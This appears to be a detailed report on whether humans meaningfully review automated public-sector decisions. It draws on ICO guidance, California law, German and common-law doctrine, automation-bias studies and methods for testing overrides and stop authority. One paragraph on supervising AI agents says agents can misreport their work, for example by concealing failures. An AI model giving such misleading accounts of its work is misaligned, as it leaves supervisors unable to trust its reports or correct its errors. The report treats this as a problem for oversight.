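- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects the person to meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. If supervisors at the benefits office carefully reviewed 100 of the day's 1,000 claims and nobody looked at the rest, the other 900 decisions would still be solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement either.

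The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. If the office's refusals go out after an hour, the 100 that nobody opens each day clearly fail the test, but the 200 that staff open in time might pass. The office would then be making both automated and human decisions through the same screen, and would need to record which were which. Australia's aged-care assessors would also fail the test, because they have no authority to alter the result.

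Under the draft's second, less obvious boundary, a system makes a "decision" only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. The ICO distinguishes this from applying a simple rule that a person has already set, such as when a business chooses which payment cards to accept and lets software reject the others. The distinction makes sense for payment cards, but in a benefits office, an automatic refusal because someone's income exceeds a limit might also count as applying a preset rule. It would then fall outside the safeguards, even though refusing a benefit plainly has a legal effect. The better reading is probably that a system which reads payslips and works out what counts as income is evaluating personal information. The final guidance should settle this.

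The consultation was due to close on 29 May 2026, with final guidance expected that summer (Hogan Lovells, 2026). Employers seem to have trouble with the existing standard. The regulator engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*).

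### Discipline and dismissal in California

California has legislated for one use, disciplining and dismissing workers. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes a package, announced on 30 September 2026, that includes the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed. The act is not yet operative. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written before the signing, gives its start date as 1 July 2027.

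Under the act, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, they must arrange a human review, notify the worker and give access to data. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) describes the reviewer's task as reviewing and corroborating the decision.

A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill shows what corroborating might involve. That version required the reviewer to investigate independently and gather supporting information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, examples of work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the employer could not corroborate the output, or the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer could not use it against the worker. The enacted wording may differ, but the approach is promising because it requires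 evidence from outside the system. A reviewer who sees only what the software displays can easily confirm its mistakes.

In an example from the ICO's draft, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The earlier Californian text would also have required the manager to look for supporting evidence if the employer relied primarily on the flag. The manager might then have learned from a supervisor that the clock at one entrance was broken.

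### Fixed rules and discretion

These tests treat all decisions of a given type alike, but what a person can usefully contribute depends on what the law leaves open. The question "Is the claimant's monthly income below €1,400?" has a right answer once the office knows the income and what counts towards it, while deciding whether a claimant's hardship is exceptional requires someone to weigh circumstances that nobody could list in advance. If the statute says the office may pay in such a case, the official also has discretion over whether to pay.

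Germany's Administrative Procedure Act contains a version of this distinction. Section 35a, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment exists where courts accept the authority's own evaluation, such as an examiner's marking. A hardship criterion does not automatically give the authority either one, because German courts treat many vague legal terms as having one correct interpretation that they can check in full. An assessor has to read the particular provision and especially check whether it says that the office "may" or "must" pay.

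Section 35a covers only fully automated decisions, so software may still recommend an answer to an official who has discretion. It also does not govern most German social benefits, which come under a separate law, Book X of the Social Code. Section 31a of that book allows full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. This rule is more useful for a benefits office, since a claimant's letter about hardship is an obvious reason to involve an official.

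Common-law countries reach a similar result through the rule against fettering discretion. A public body may adopt a policy for using its discretion, but it must be willing to listen to anyone with a reason to depart from that policy. The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The ministry refused investment grants for items costing less than £25 each, which ruled out the company's gas cylinders, although it had spent over £4 million on them in total. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry was entitled to have a policy and had considered the company's arguments.

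In another case from 1970, *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, the court quashed the housing minister's refusal of permission to dig gravel on farmland. He had refused because the agriculture minister objected, and his policy was to refuse whenever that happened. The court found that he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A caseworker who refuses every hardship request that the software recommends refusing is in a similar position.

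An office can also fetter its discretion through the design of a form. If the online claim form has no space for unusual circumstances, and the caseworker sees only the completed fields, the office has excluded those circumstances before anyone makes a decision. The assessor should therefore follow a hardship letter through the system to check whether it reaches the person who signs the decision.

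Australia's statutes and guidance differ on automating discretionary decisions. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department use computer programs for any purpose for which that person may make decisions, and treats the program's decisions as that person's own. The wording does not exclude discretionary decisions. But in 2004 the Administrative Review Council, an official advisory body, advised against automating them, although it accepted that software could guide an official through the relevant considerations. Section 6A settles who is legally responsible for a program's decision, but does not ensure that the decision reflects what a proper use of discretion would require.

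Where no such statute applies, it may be unclear whether anyone has made a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt in return for a lump sum. The taxpayer paid the lump sum, but two of the three judges held that the letter did not record a decision, because the officer had never gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The taxpayer therefore lost the waiver, whereas in the SCHUFA case the absence of a human decision gave OQ extra protection.

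### Individual judgement or consistency

The rules on discretion are based on the assumption that individual judgement is worth having. The usual reason is that legislators can't foresee every case, so a fixed rule will sometimes have unintended results. For example, a claimant may earn slightly too much to qualify but have spent the month's wages on a child's funeral. People may also have a legitimate interest in explaining themselves to someone who can respond, even if the decision doesn't change.

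The opposing argument is that officials differ, and a person's outcome should not depend on which official they get. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another. Differences in the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large. People can at least inspect a fixed rule, and legislators can correct it for everyone at once.

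The better choice depends partly on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 30 of the benefits office's daily claims cite hardship, and 20 of those should succeed. A fixed rule wrongly refuses two of the 20, always because its list omits their circumstances. Caseworkers using their own judgement wrongly refuse three.

Whether the rule or individual judgement leaves fewer people wrongly refused depends on how many ask for a review. A reviewer who applies the same rule will uphold both of its mistakes. A second caseworker who judges independently, with the same 15% error rate, will correct 85% of the first caseworker's mistakes. If everyone wrongly refused asks for a review, an average of 0.45 wrong refusals a day remain. If only a quarter ask, about 2.4 remain, slightly more than the two left by the rule. On these figures, individual judgement does better only if about 40% or more of those wrongly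 refused ask for a review.

The calculation favours judgement in one respect, because colleagues in the same office probably share some blind spots. It also ignores claims that were wrongly granted. Still, it suggests that an office relying on judgement needs a review process that claimants can easily use, and that an office relying on a rule needs someone who is allowed to depart from it.

### Language models and open-ended facts

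Until recently, the legal line between rules and discretion roughly matched what computers could do. Conventional software needed a claim broken into fields and conditions, so it could do little with a letter about a funeral. A language model can compare that letter with the office's guidance and past cases, recommend an answer and draft the reasons. The claim that machines can't take account of unexpected facts is therefore no longer a good argument for human discretion. The Australian advice of 2004 concerned expert systems, which apply encoded rules, so part of its reasoning needs revisiting.

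Most of the legal limits remain. Section 35a depends on whether the authority has discretion, regardless of how well software might exercise it. Under the rule against fettering, the official who has the power to decide must keep an open mind, and a model's careful reading of the letter doesn't by itself meet that requirement. A model could make such decisions only if legislators chose to allow it.

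Automation also changes the balance between judgement and consistency. If one model handled every hardship request, the outcome would no longer depend on which of ten caseworkers a claimant got. But if the model gave too little weight to funeral costs, it would do so for everyone, and a review by the same model would offer little protection. The model might also respond differently when the same facts were worded differently, which would favour people who write well. An office can test for this more easily with a model than with its staff, by submitting one letter a hundred times with a single detail changed.

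The drafted reasons are harder to rely on, because a model can write a fluent justification for either outcome, and the justification may not describe what produced the recommendation. A caseworker who reads a persuasive draft before reading the claimant's letter will find it harder to reach an independent view. To avoid this, the model could find the relevant provisions and guidance without recommending an outcome. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool that supplies only such general references as potentially preparatory, so this design might also reduce the provider's legal duties.

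### HART and quasi-automation

Durham Constabulary's tool for rating suspects, described earlier, was called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It helped custody officers decide whether to charge a suspect or offer them a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS cites observers who said the scores guided these decisions, and reports a concern that the tool could become an automated decision-maker in practice if officers relied on it heavily.

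In 2019 Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, used the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements like this, where people formally make the decisions but are influenced by a system's recommendations. According to the EDPS, the process is in effect automated if officers accept a rating mainly because a machine produced it, but not if they examine the suspect's history and reach the same conclusion. Records that contain only the rating and the outcome don't show which of these happened. Police in the UK now work under a similar legal test to other organisations, since section 50A of the Data Protection Act (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018) also depends on meaningful human involvement.

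Given this uncertainty, the EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it were acting autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to apply effective oversight. The EDPS offers this as good practice and expressly not as a legal interpretation. The presumption of automation would not by itself make Article 22 apply.

The presumption is still a sensible default for an assessor. The deployer controls the logs, the staffing and the design of the screen, so it is far better placed than a claimant to show that its staff really decide. The weak point is the phrase "rely heavily", because frequent agreement with the system does not alone prove heavy reliance. Managers might also conclude that the caseworkers are pointless and remove them. The presumption works better if the deployer can rebut it, for example by showing that caseworkers catch wrong recommendations in tests.

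### Two refusals at the benefits office

An assessor can combine these tests into six questions. They begin with what the law leaves to judgement, because this determines what a meaningful review involves. The examples are two refusals in the version of the office where staff confirm every decision. In the first, the system calculates a claimant's income as €1,450, above the €1,400 limit. In the second, the law allows the office to pay someone above the limit in exceptional hardship, and the system recommends refusing a claimant who has written about funeral costs.

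| Question | Income above the limit | Hardship not exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the law set a fixed test or call for judgement? | Fixed test | Judgement, then a choice whether to pay |
| 2. Does the system evaluate this particular claimant? | Yes, if it works out what counts as income | Yes |
| 3. Does a person examine every case before the refusal takes effect? | Only if the caseworker checks the payslips | Only if the caseworker reads the letter |
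| 4. Can that person reach a different result? | Yes, by correcting the figures, but not by waiving the limit | Yes in law; doubtful in 3.6 minutes |
| 5. Do staff follow the output because they have checked it? | Unknown; presume automation | Unknown; presume automation |
| 6. May the office leave the decision to the system? | Possibly, if a law permits it and safeguards exist | Generally not, where an official must exercise the discretion |

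If the answer to question 3 or 4 is no, the refusal is automated and the assessor can skip to question 6. Question 5 is for cases where a review formally exists and seems possible in practice. In those cases, the presumption stands until the office produces evidence against it.

A presumption of automation leads to different remedies for the two refusals. For the income refusal, the office could accept that the decision is automated and provide the required safeguards, including an explanation of the calculation and a person who will look at missing or wrong payslips. In the EU, it would also need a law that authorises the automated decision, since a public authority can rarely rely on a contract or on freely given consent. This approach may well serve claimants better than having someone sign the refusal after checking only that 1,450 is more than 1,400.

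An official is supposed to exercise the discretion in the hardship refusal, so better explanations are not enough. The office has to make sure the caseworker actually decides, by showing the letter first, leaving out the recommendation and allowing time to think. If each of the 30 daily hardship claims took 20 minutes, they would use 600 of the office's 3,600 working minutes. The other 970 claims would get about 3.1 minutes each instead of 3.6.

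The same claimant may receive both refusals in one letter with one signature. The assessor should still record them as two decisions, because a caseworker may have checked the income carefully but never opened the letter about the funeral.

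## Testing whether staff can and do override single decisions

The benefits office can rebut the presumption of automation by showing that its caseworkers correct wrong recommendations. Showing that they are allowed to isn't enough, because an override takes several steps and can fail at any of them.

Take the claimant whose income the system calculated as €1,450, above the €1,400 limit. Suppose €120 of this was a refund of travel expenses, which the law does not count as income, so the office should pay the claim. Five things have to happen before it does:

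1. The caseworker notices that something may be wrong. The screen shows only a total of €1,450, which looks like any other total.
2. The caseworker finds the information to judge it, which means opening the payslip, where the refund has its own line, and knowing the rule on expenses.
3. The caseworker has the authority to correct the figure and enough time to do it.
4. The caseworker records the reason, so that a supervisor or a court can follow it later.
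5. The new decision takes effect. If a program recalculates open claims overnight from the original data, it may restore the refusal.

A manual that says "caseworkers may override the recommendation" covers half of the third step.

### What the person needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define when a person overseeing a system is effective at reducing its risks. They argue that the person must meet four conditions:

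- causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

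Staff lack causal power over a decision if their only controls are "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. An override button is a pseudo-option if an overnight program reverses every correction. If the button works but using it takes ten minutes and leads to an awkward talk with a supervisor, it is a real option, though an unattractive one. Repairing the software fixes the first problem, but the second requires making overrides less burdensome for the caseworker.

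The conditions probably affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. These results describe feelings, not measured performance, but caseworkers in an office that discourages overrides may stop looking for errors.

Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions together sufficient for moral responsibility. On that view, a caseworker who could not see the payslip is not to blame for the wrong refusal, even though they signed it. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each condition is enough in a given job, so an assessor has to find out by measuring what staff actually do.

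### Poland's job seekers and Australia's Robodebt

Counsellors in Poland's employment offices had the authority to change a job seeker's category but changed only 0.58% of the categories, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Not knowing about the option explains little of this, since 49.3% of counsellors had used it at least once.

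The software's design made agreement easier. A counsellor who changed a category had to type a justification and saw a green warning that the system recorded all changes, which the ministry could then inspect. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a recommendation in case it turns out to be correct. Staff can blame the system if they accept a wrong recommendation, but have to answer personally for overriding a correct one. An office could reduce this imbalance by also asking staff to justify a random sample of the refusals they accept.

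The interviews used to assign the categories were also short. They averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of them took four minutes or less.

But the 0.58% figure understates the counsellors' influence, because they also decided how to enter people's answers. The software offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for people whose problem was having no address. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list from job seekers, who therefore could not correct the choice. The system recorded the resulting category as unchanged. To detect this kind of influence, an assessor can give several caseworkers the same facts and compare what they enter.

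Staff discretion also sometimes worked against job seekers. One strategy was to place homeless people in the lowest category whatever their score, which excluded them from most forms of support. The government later decided to abolish the system, though not because of the overrides. Its decision followed a 2018 ruling by Poland's Constitutional Court that parliament, rather than the government, should have defined which data the tool used.

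Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, largely removed the person who might have noticed an error. It identified suspected benefit overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging gives A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

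Before Robodebt, officials gathered evidence such as payslips and only then raised a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with records that were years old. In 2020 the government announced it would refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. A caseworker with the payslips could have spotted the mistake in a single file, but overriding one debt at a time would have been a poor remedy because the averaging rule produced the same mistake for everyone with irregular earnings.

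### Automation bias

People may accept a wrong output even when they have the relevant information in front of them. In an experiment that the EDPS describes, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings presented as coming from an AI system. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reports that the least experienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

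Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors rather than of cases, so we can't tell from it whether the clinicians made more mistakes with the tool than without it. If the benefits office's caseworkers signed off on every decision, all 50 of the day's errors would come from accepting the system's output, even though the system is right 95% of the time.

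Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence against it. Training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, partly because inattention is often sensible. A caseworker who checks 100 recommendations will find about 95 of the checks unnecessary, and after some months people check less, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

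### Frequent overrides can be bad ones

The opposite failure is to reject the system's advice often but for the wrong reasons. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in about 55% of cases and were equally likely to follow either system, so their frequent rejections gave no particular protection against discrimination.

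EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that fair advice reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which Sterz and colleagues would class as a problem of intentions. The study was also a hard test of individual review, because discrimination is often invisible in a single file. A loan officer who sees one rejected woman can't tell whether the system would have accepted an identical man. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor the results of many decisions together. This kind of bias is mainly a matter for systemic oversight.

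The best field evidence on overrides comes from Sweden's employment service, where an algorithm recommends that job seekers either look for work on their own or join a support programme. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The booking system assigned job seekers to caseworkers more or less at random, which let Rambjer estimate what would have happened if the caseworkers had always followed the algorithm.

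One of the service's aims is to support the people most likely to stay unemployed. If caseworkers do this well, most of the people they leave to search alone should find jobs. The share who found jobs was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Departing from its recommendations also lowered employment overall. The algorithm itself classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, against 57% for random classification, and the service updated it in 2023 because it performed poorly.

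Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, and these reasons helped to explain the result. When their reason was that someone was likely to find a job anyway, they chose better than chance. Rambjer infers that poor prediction alone is unlikely to explain the worse results and that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims too. Rambjer could not have drawn this inference from a log that recorded only the overrides and not the reasons for them.

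Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

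The study covers one county and measures whether staff resisted wrong scores, not whether children were safer. Its results may differ from Sweden's because the errors were of different types. The Allegheny fault affected the data behind the scores, and call workers could check the scores against the caller's account and the family's records. The Swedish caseworkers had the harder task of predicting someone's future better than a statistical model could. A travel refund counted as income is closer to the Allegheny case, so caseworkers at the benefits office may be able to catch such errors if they open the payslip.

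### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes they make people trust wrong outputs more.

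The second part of the argument is that an agency can use oversight policies to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, by answering every doubt with the assurance that a person makes the final decision. The agency can also blame that person if something goes wrong. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

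Green also sees a contradiction in the reasoning of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it anyway. But risk scores are useless if they never change a sentence, and if they do, the court needed to decide whether they were good enough to be used that way.

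Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. If an algorithm needs many overrides to be acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

One reply is that the evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did find a system's errors, and research on designs that help them do so. The Allegheny study, which Green acknowledges, also supports this reply. Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together* connects it with fairness in a broad sense that includes accountability and empathy. This has some merit, since a claimant may value being able to explain a funeral bill to a person. But a caseworker who signs without reading offers no empathy and little accountability.

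Green's advice to fix or abandon an algorithm that needs many overrides is too strict when the alternative is worse. If caseworkers working alone would get 100 claims a day wrong, a system that gets 50 wrong is an improvement, and a review that reduces the errors to 20 improves it further. The argument about legitimacy is stronger. An office that cites human review as a safeguard should be able to say how many errors the review removes, but few of the figures offices routinely collect measure this.

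### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of outputs that operators override, is the figure most likely to be available. Suppose two offices, North and South, each process 1,000 claims a day with the same system, which gives each office 50 wrong recommendations. Each office overrides 50 recommendations a day, a rate of 5%.

| | North | South | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
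| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Errors left | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 80% | 10% | 0% |

The number of errors left is the original 50, minus those staff correct, plus those they introduce. For North, that is 50 − 40 + 10 = 20, and for South, 50 − 5 + 45 = 90. South's claimants would face fewer errors if caseworkers approved every decision unread, since only the original 50 would remain. South's caseworkers do hardly better than chance, since 50 overrides chosen at random would correct 2.5 errors on average and introduce 47.5, leaving 95.

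When a decision has only two possible outcomes, grant or refuse, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. When caseworkers also set amounts, the condition is stricter because they can replace one wrong figure with another.

If the assessor knows the system's error rate, a very low override rate can show that staff are leaving errors uncorrected. At Poland's rate of 0.58%, the office would override about six recommendations a day. Even if all six overrides were right, 44 errors would remain. A high rate doesn't show that staff are correcting the errors. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. That might tempt a manager to set a target for overrides, but North and South would both meet a target of 5%.

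The assessor should also count wrong refusals and wrong grants separately, because 20 errors that deny people money they are owed are a different problem from 20 small overpayments.

### What 3.6 minutes allows

The office's staffing allows 3.6 minutes a claim. If deciding a claim properly from the original documents takes 12 minutes, the office would need 34 caseworkers instead of ten to do this for every claim. Checking a recommendation is not necessarily quicker than deciding from scratch. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one, because the reviewer also has to work out whether the algorithm's prediction is more likely to be right than their own.

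Overrides also take time. Suppose that correcting a claim and writing the reason takes ten extra minutes. A caseworker who catches all five of the day's wrong recommendations spends 50 of 360 minutes on corrections, which leaves 3.1 minutes to review each of the 100 claims. If managers rank staff by claims closed, the caseworker who corrects the most errors will look slowest.

In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of three domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades. These findings are participants' opinions, so they don't establish which approach catches more errors.

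Software can also select the cases for review. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. Suppose this method sends 200 of the office's claims to caseworkers, including 35 of the 50 that the system would get wrong. Staff could then spend 18 minutes on each, but even perfect review would leave the other 15 errors. The remaining 800 decisions would also become fully automated, which has legal consequences.

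People who supervise AI agents have the same shortage of time and more to check. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so its users look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents can also describe their own work misleadingly, for example by concealing failures. In the benefits office, a supervisor might approve closing a claim because the agent reports that it emailed the claimant twice. To judge that request, the supervisor needs the mail server's record as well as the agent's summary.

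### Planted errors

The most direct test is to put wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch. Airports test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. The office should use invented claimants, so that no real person loses money if a caseworker misses an error.

Planting one test claim per caseworker per day takes about 1% of the working time and, with ten caseworkers, yields 200 test claims in a month of 20 working days. If the caseworkers catch 50 of them, the estimated catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 32%. With only 20 test claims and five catches, the interval would run from about 9% to 49%, which is too wide to be very useful.

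The planted errors should resemble real ones in type and difficulty. An income of €14,500 that should be €1,450 is easy to spot, so including it would overstate how well staff catch real errors. The test should use errors like those found in past appeals, plus some that claimants would be unlikely to notice. The number of planted errors also has to stay small, because staff who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes will become more alert than on a normal day.

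Managers should tell staff about the tests, but not which claims are involved, and should not use the results to punish individuals. Otherwise caseworkers may protect themselves by overriding more often, as in South. The tests may also help staff notice real errors, since Sterz and colleagues note that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later.

### Blind second decisions

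To measure how often caseworkers would be right without the system, which planted errors don't show, the office can give a sample of real claims to a second caseworker, who sees the original documents but neither the recommendation nor the first decision. At 12 minutes each, 200 claims take 40 hours, about 3% of the month's casework time. Where the two caseworkers disagree, experienced staff with plenty of time should determine the right answer. They should also check some claims where the two agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

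The comparison also measures how much the recommendation sways people. Suppose the system recommends refusing 100 of the sampled claims, and caseworkers who saw the recommendation refused 98 of them, while those who decided without seeing it refused 89. The gap of nine suggests that the recommendation influences decisions, though this may be for the better if the system was right about those nine. Two people who decide without the recommendation will also disagree sometimes, so a third caseworker should decide part of the sample the same way to show how much disagreement is normal.

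Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding standard of oversight "synergy", meaning that people and the system together do better than either does alone. Nobody can tell whether an office meets this standard without knowing how well its staff decide alone, which can be measured from their blind decisions.

If the gap turns out to be large and harmful, the office could routinely withhold the recommendation on some claims until the caseworker has decided. Sterz and colleagues report that people seem to be less influenced by a system's answer when they have to think about the case themselves first, although they like such systems less.

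### Sampled logs and time per case

The two tests above give little information about cases where staff override a correct recommendation. To assess those cases, reviewers need to re-examine real overrides and some accepted recommendations. A simple random sample of 100 claims would contain only about five overrides, so it is better to sample the two groups separately.

Suppose reviewers examine all 50 of a day's overrides in North and find that 40 were right. They also examine 200 of the 950 accepted recommendations and find two errors, which suggests about ten in the full 950. In South, they would expect nine or ten errors in a sample of that size. Two hundred claims are therefore enough to distinguish between offices this different, but not to measure North's errors precisely, because two errors in 200 are compatible with anything from one to 34 a day. Finding ten errors in 1,000 accepted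 claims would narrow the range to between five and 17. Examining that many claims at 12 minutes each would take 200 hours, a sixth of the office's monthly casework time, which is a good reason to use planted errors as well.

The reviewers should follow each override through to the payment. They may find that a supervisor reversed the override, or that the money arrived two months late.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because most systems already record when staff open and close a file. The average can hide large differences between cases. A caseworker who spends one minute on each of 80 claims and 14 minutes on each of the other 20 averages 3.6 minutes, the same as one who spends 3.6 minutes on every claim. The uneven pattern may be better if the 20 claims are the difficult ones. A short time is most informative when it rules out a proper check, for example when someone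 signs a refusal 15 seconds after opening a file with a four-page hardship letter. A long time is weak evidence of a proper check, since the caseworker may have left the file open while doing something else.

### Finding the step that fails

A catch rate of 25% shows that overrides fail but not why. The office can find out by recording how far each planted error gets through the steps of an override. This requires one addition to the screen, a button that lets a caseworker mark a doubt without changing the decision. The results for the 200 test claims might look like this:

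| Stage reached | Test claims |
|---|---|
| System shows a wrong recommendation | 200 |
| Caseworker opens the document that reveals the error | 120 |
| Caseworker marks a doubt | 90 |
| Caseworker overrides and records the reason | 50 |
| Corrected decision reaches the payment file | 46 |

In 80 cases nobody opened the document, which suggests too little time or attention. In another 30, the caseworker opened it but missed the problem, so training or a clearer display might help. The 40 cases in which the caseworker suspected an error but still signed are the most revealing. The office should ask those caseworkers whether they lacked authority, lacked time or feared the consequences.

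If all 90 doubts had led to overrides, the catch rate would have been 45% instead of 25%, even with staff no better at spotting errors. Before encouraging staff to act on every doubt, the office should check how often they mark doubts about correct recommendations, since acting on those would add errors. The four corrections never reached the payment file because of a software fault, which training caseworkers will not fix.

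## Testing whether operators can stop the system

Suppose a software update makes the benefits office's system count every travel refund as income. Caseworkers can override the mistakes they notice, but someone has to stop the system to prevent more. An assessor should find out who could stop it and how many claims it would get wrong before then.

### What a stop has to settle

The obvious thing to look for is a button. But as the legal scholar Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a button achieves little unless an organisation has also settled who may press it and when. Perez asks four questions about any stop:

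- What can people halt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who has the authority to halt it?
- What evidence is enough to justify halting it?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

It is easy to confuse the question of what evidence is enough to halt a system with the question of whose knowledge counts. A sudden rise in refusals might be enough evidence to halt the benefits system. Whose knowledge counts depends on whether the office would act on a caseworker's report of that rise or wait for the provider's engineers to confirm it.

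Perez also criticises AI laws for leaving two more questions open: what state the halted system should be in and when it may start again. An assessor can put all six questions to the office and compare its answers with the ones below.

| Question | Answer that settles little | Answer that staff could act on |
|---|---|---|
| What is halted? | The system | Housing recommendations, all recommendations or outgoing letters, each separately |
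| Who may halt it? | Management | The duty supervisor or a named deputy, without asking anyone |
| On what evidence? | A serious malfunction | A set number of refusals in an hour, or the same error reported by three caseworkers |
| Whose knowledge counts? | The provider's | Any caseworker may recommend a halt, and the supervisor must reply within 15 minutes |
| What is the safe state? | Off | No new letters leave, current payments continue, unfinished claims return to the queue |
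| When may it resume? | When it is fixed | When a second person has rechecked a sample of claims |

### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. One, for AI agents that run across several companies' systems, raises its own problems. The other three come from older machines, and each adds something an office needs to get right.

People can fail to use a stop button even when anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe, as on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another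 person that July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, although publicity about the death could have had the same effect.

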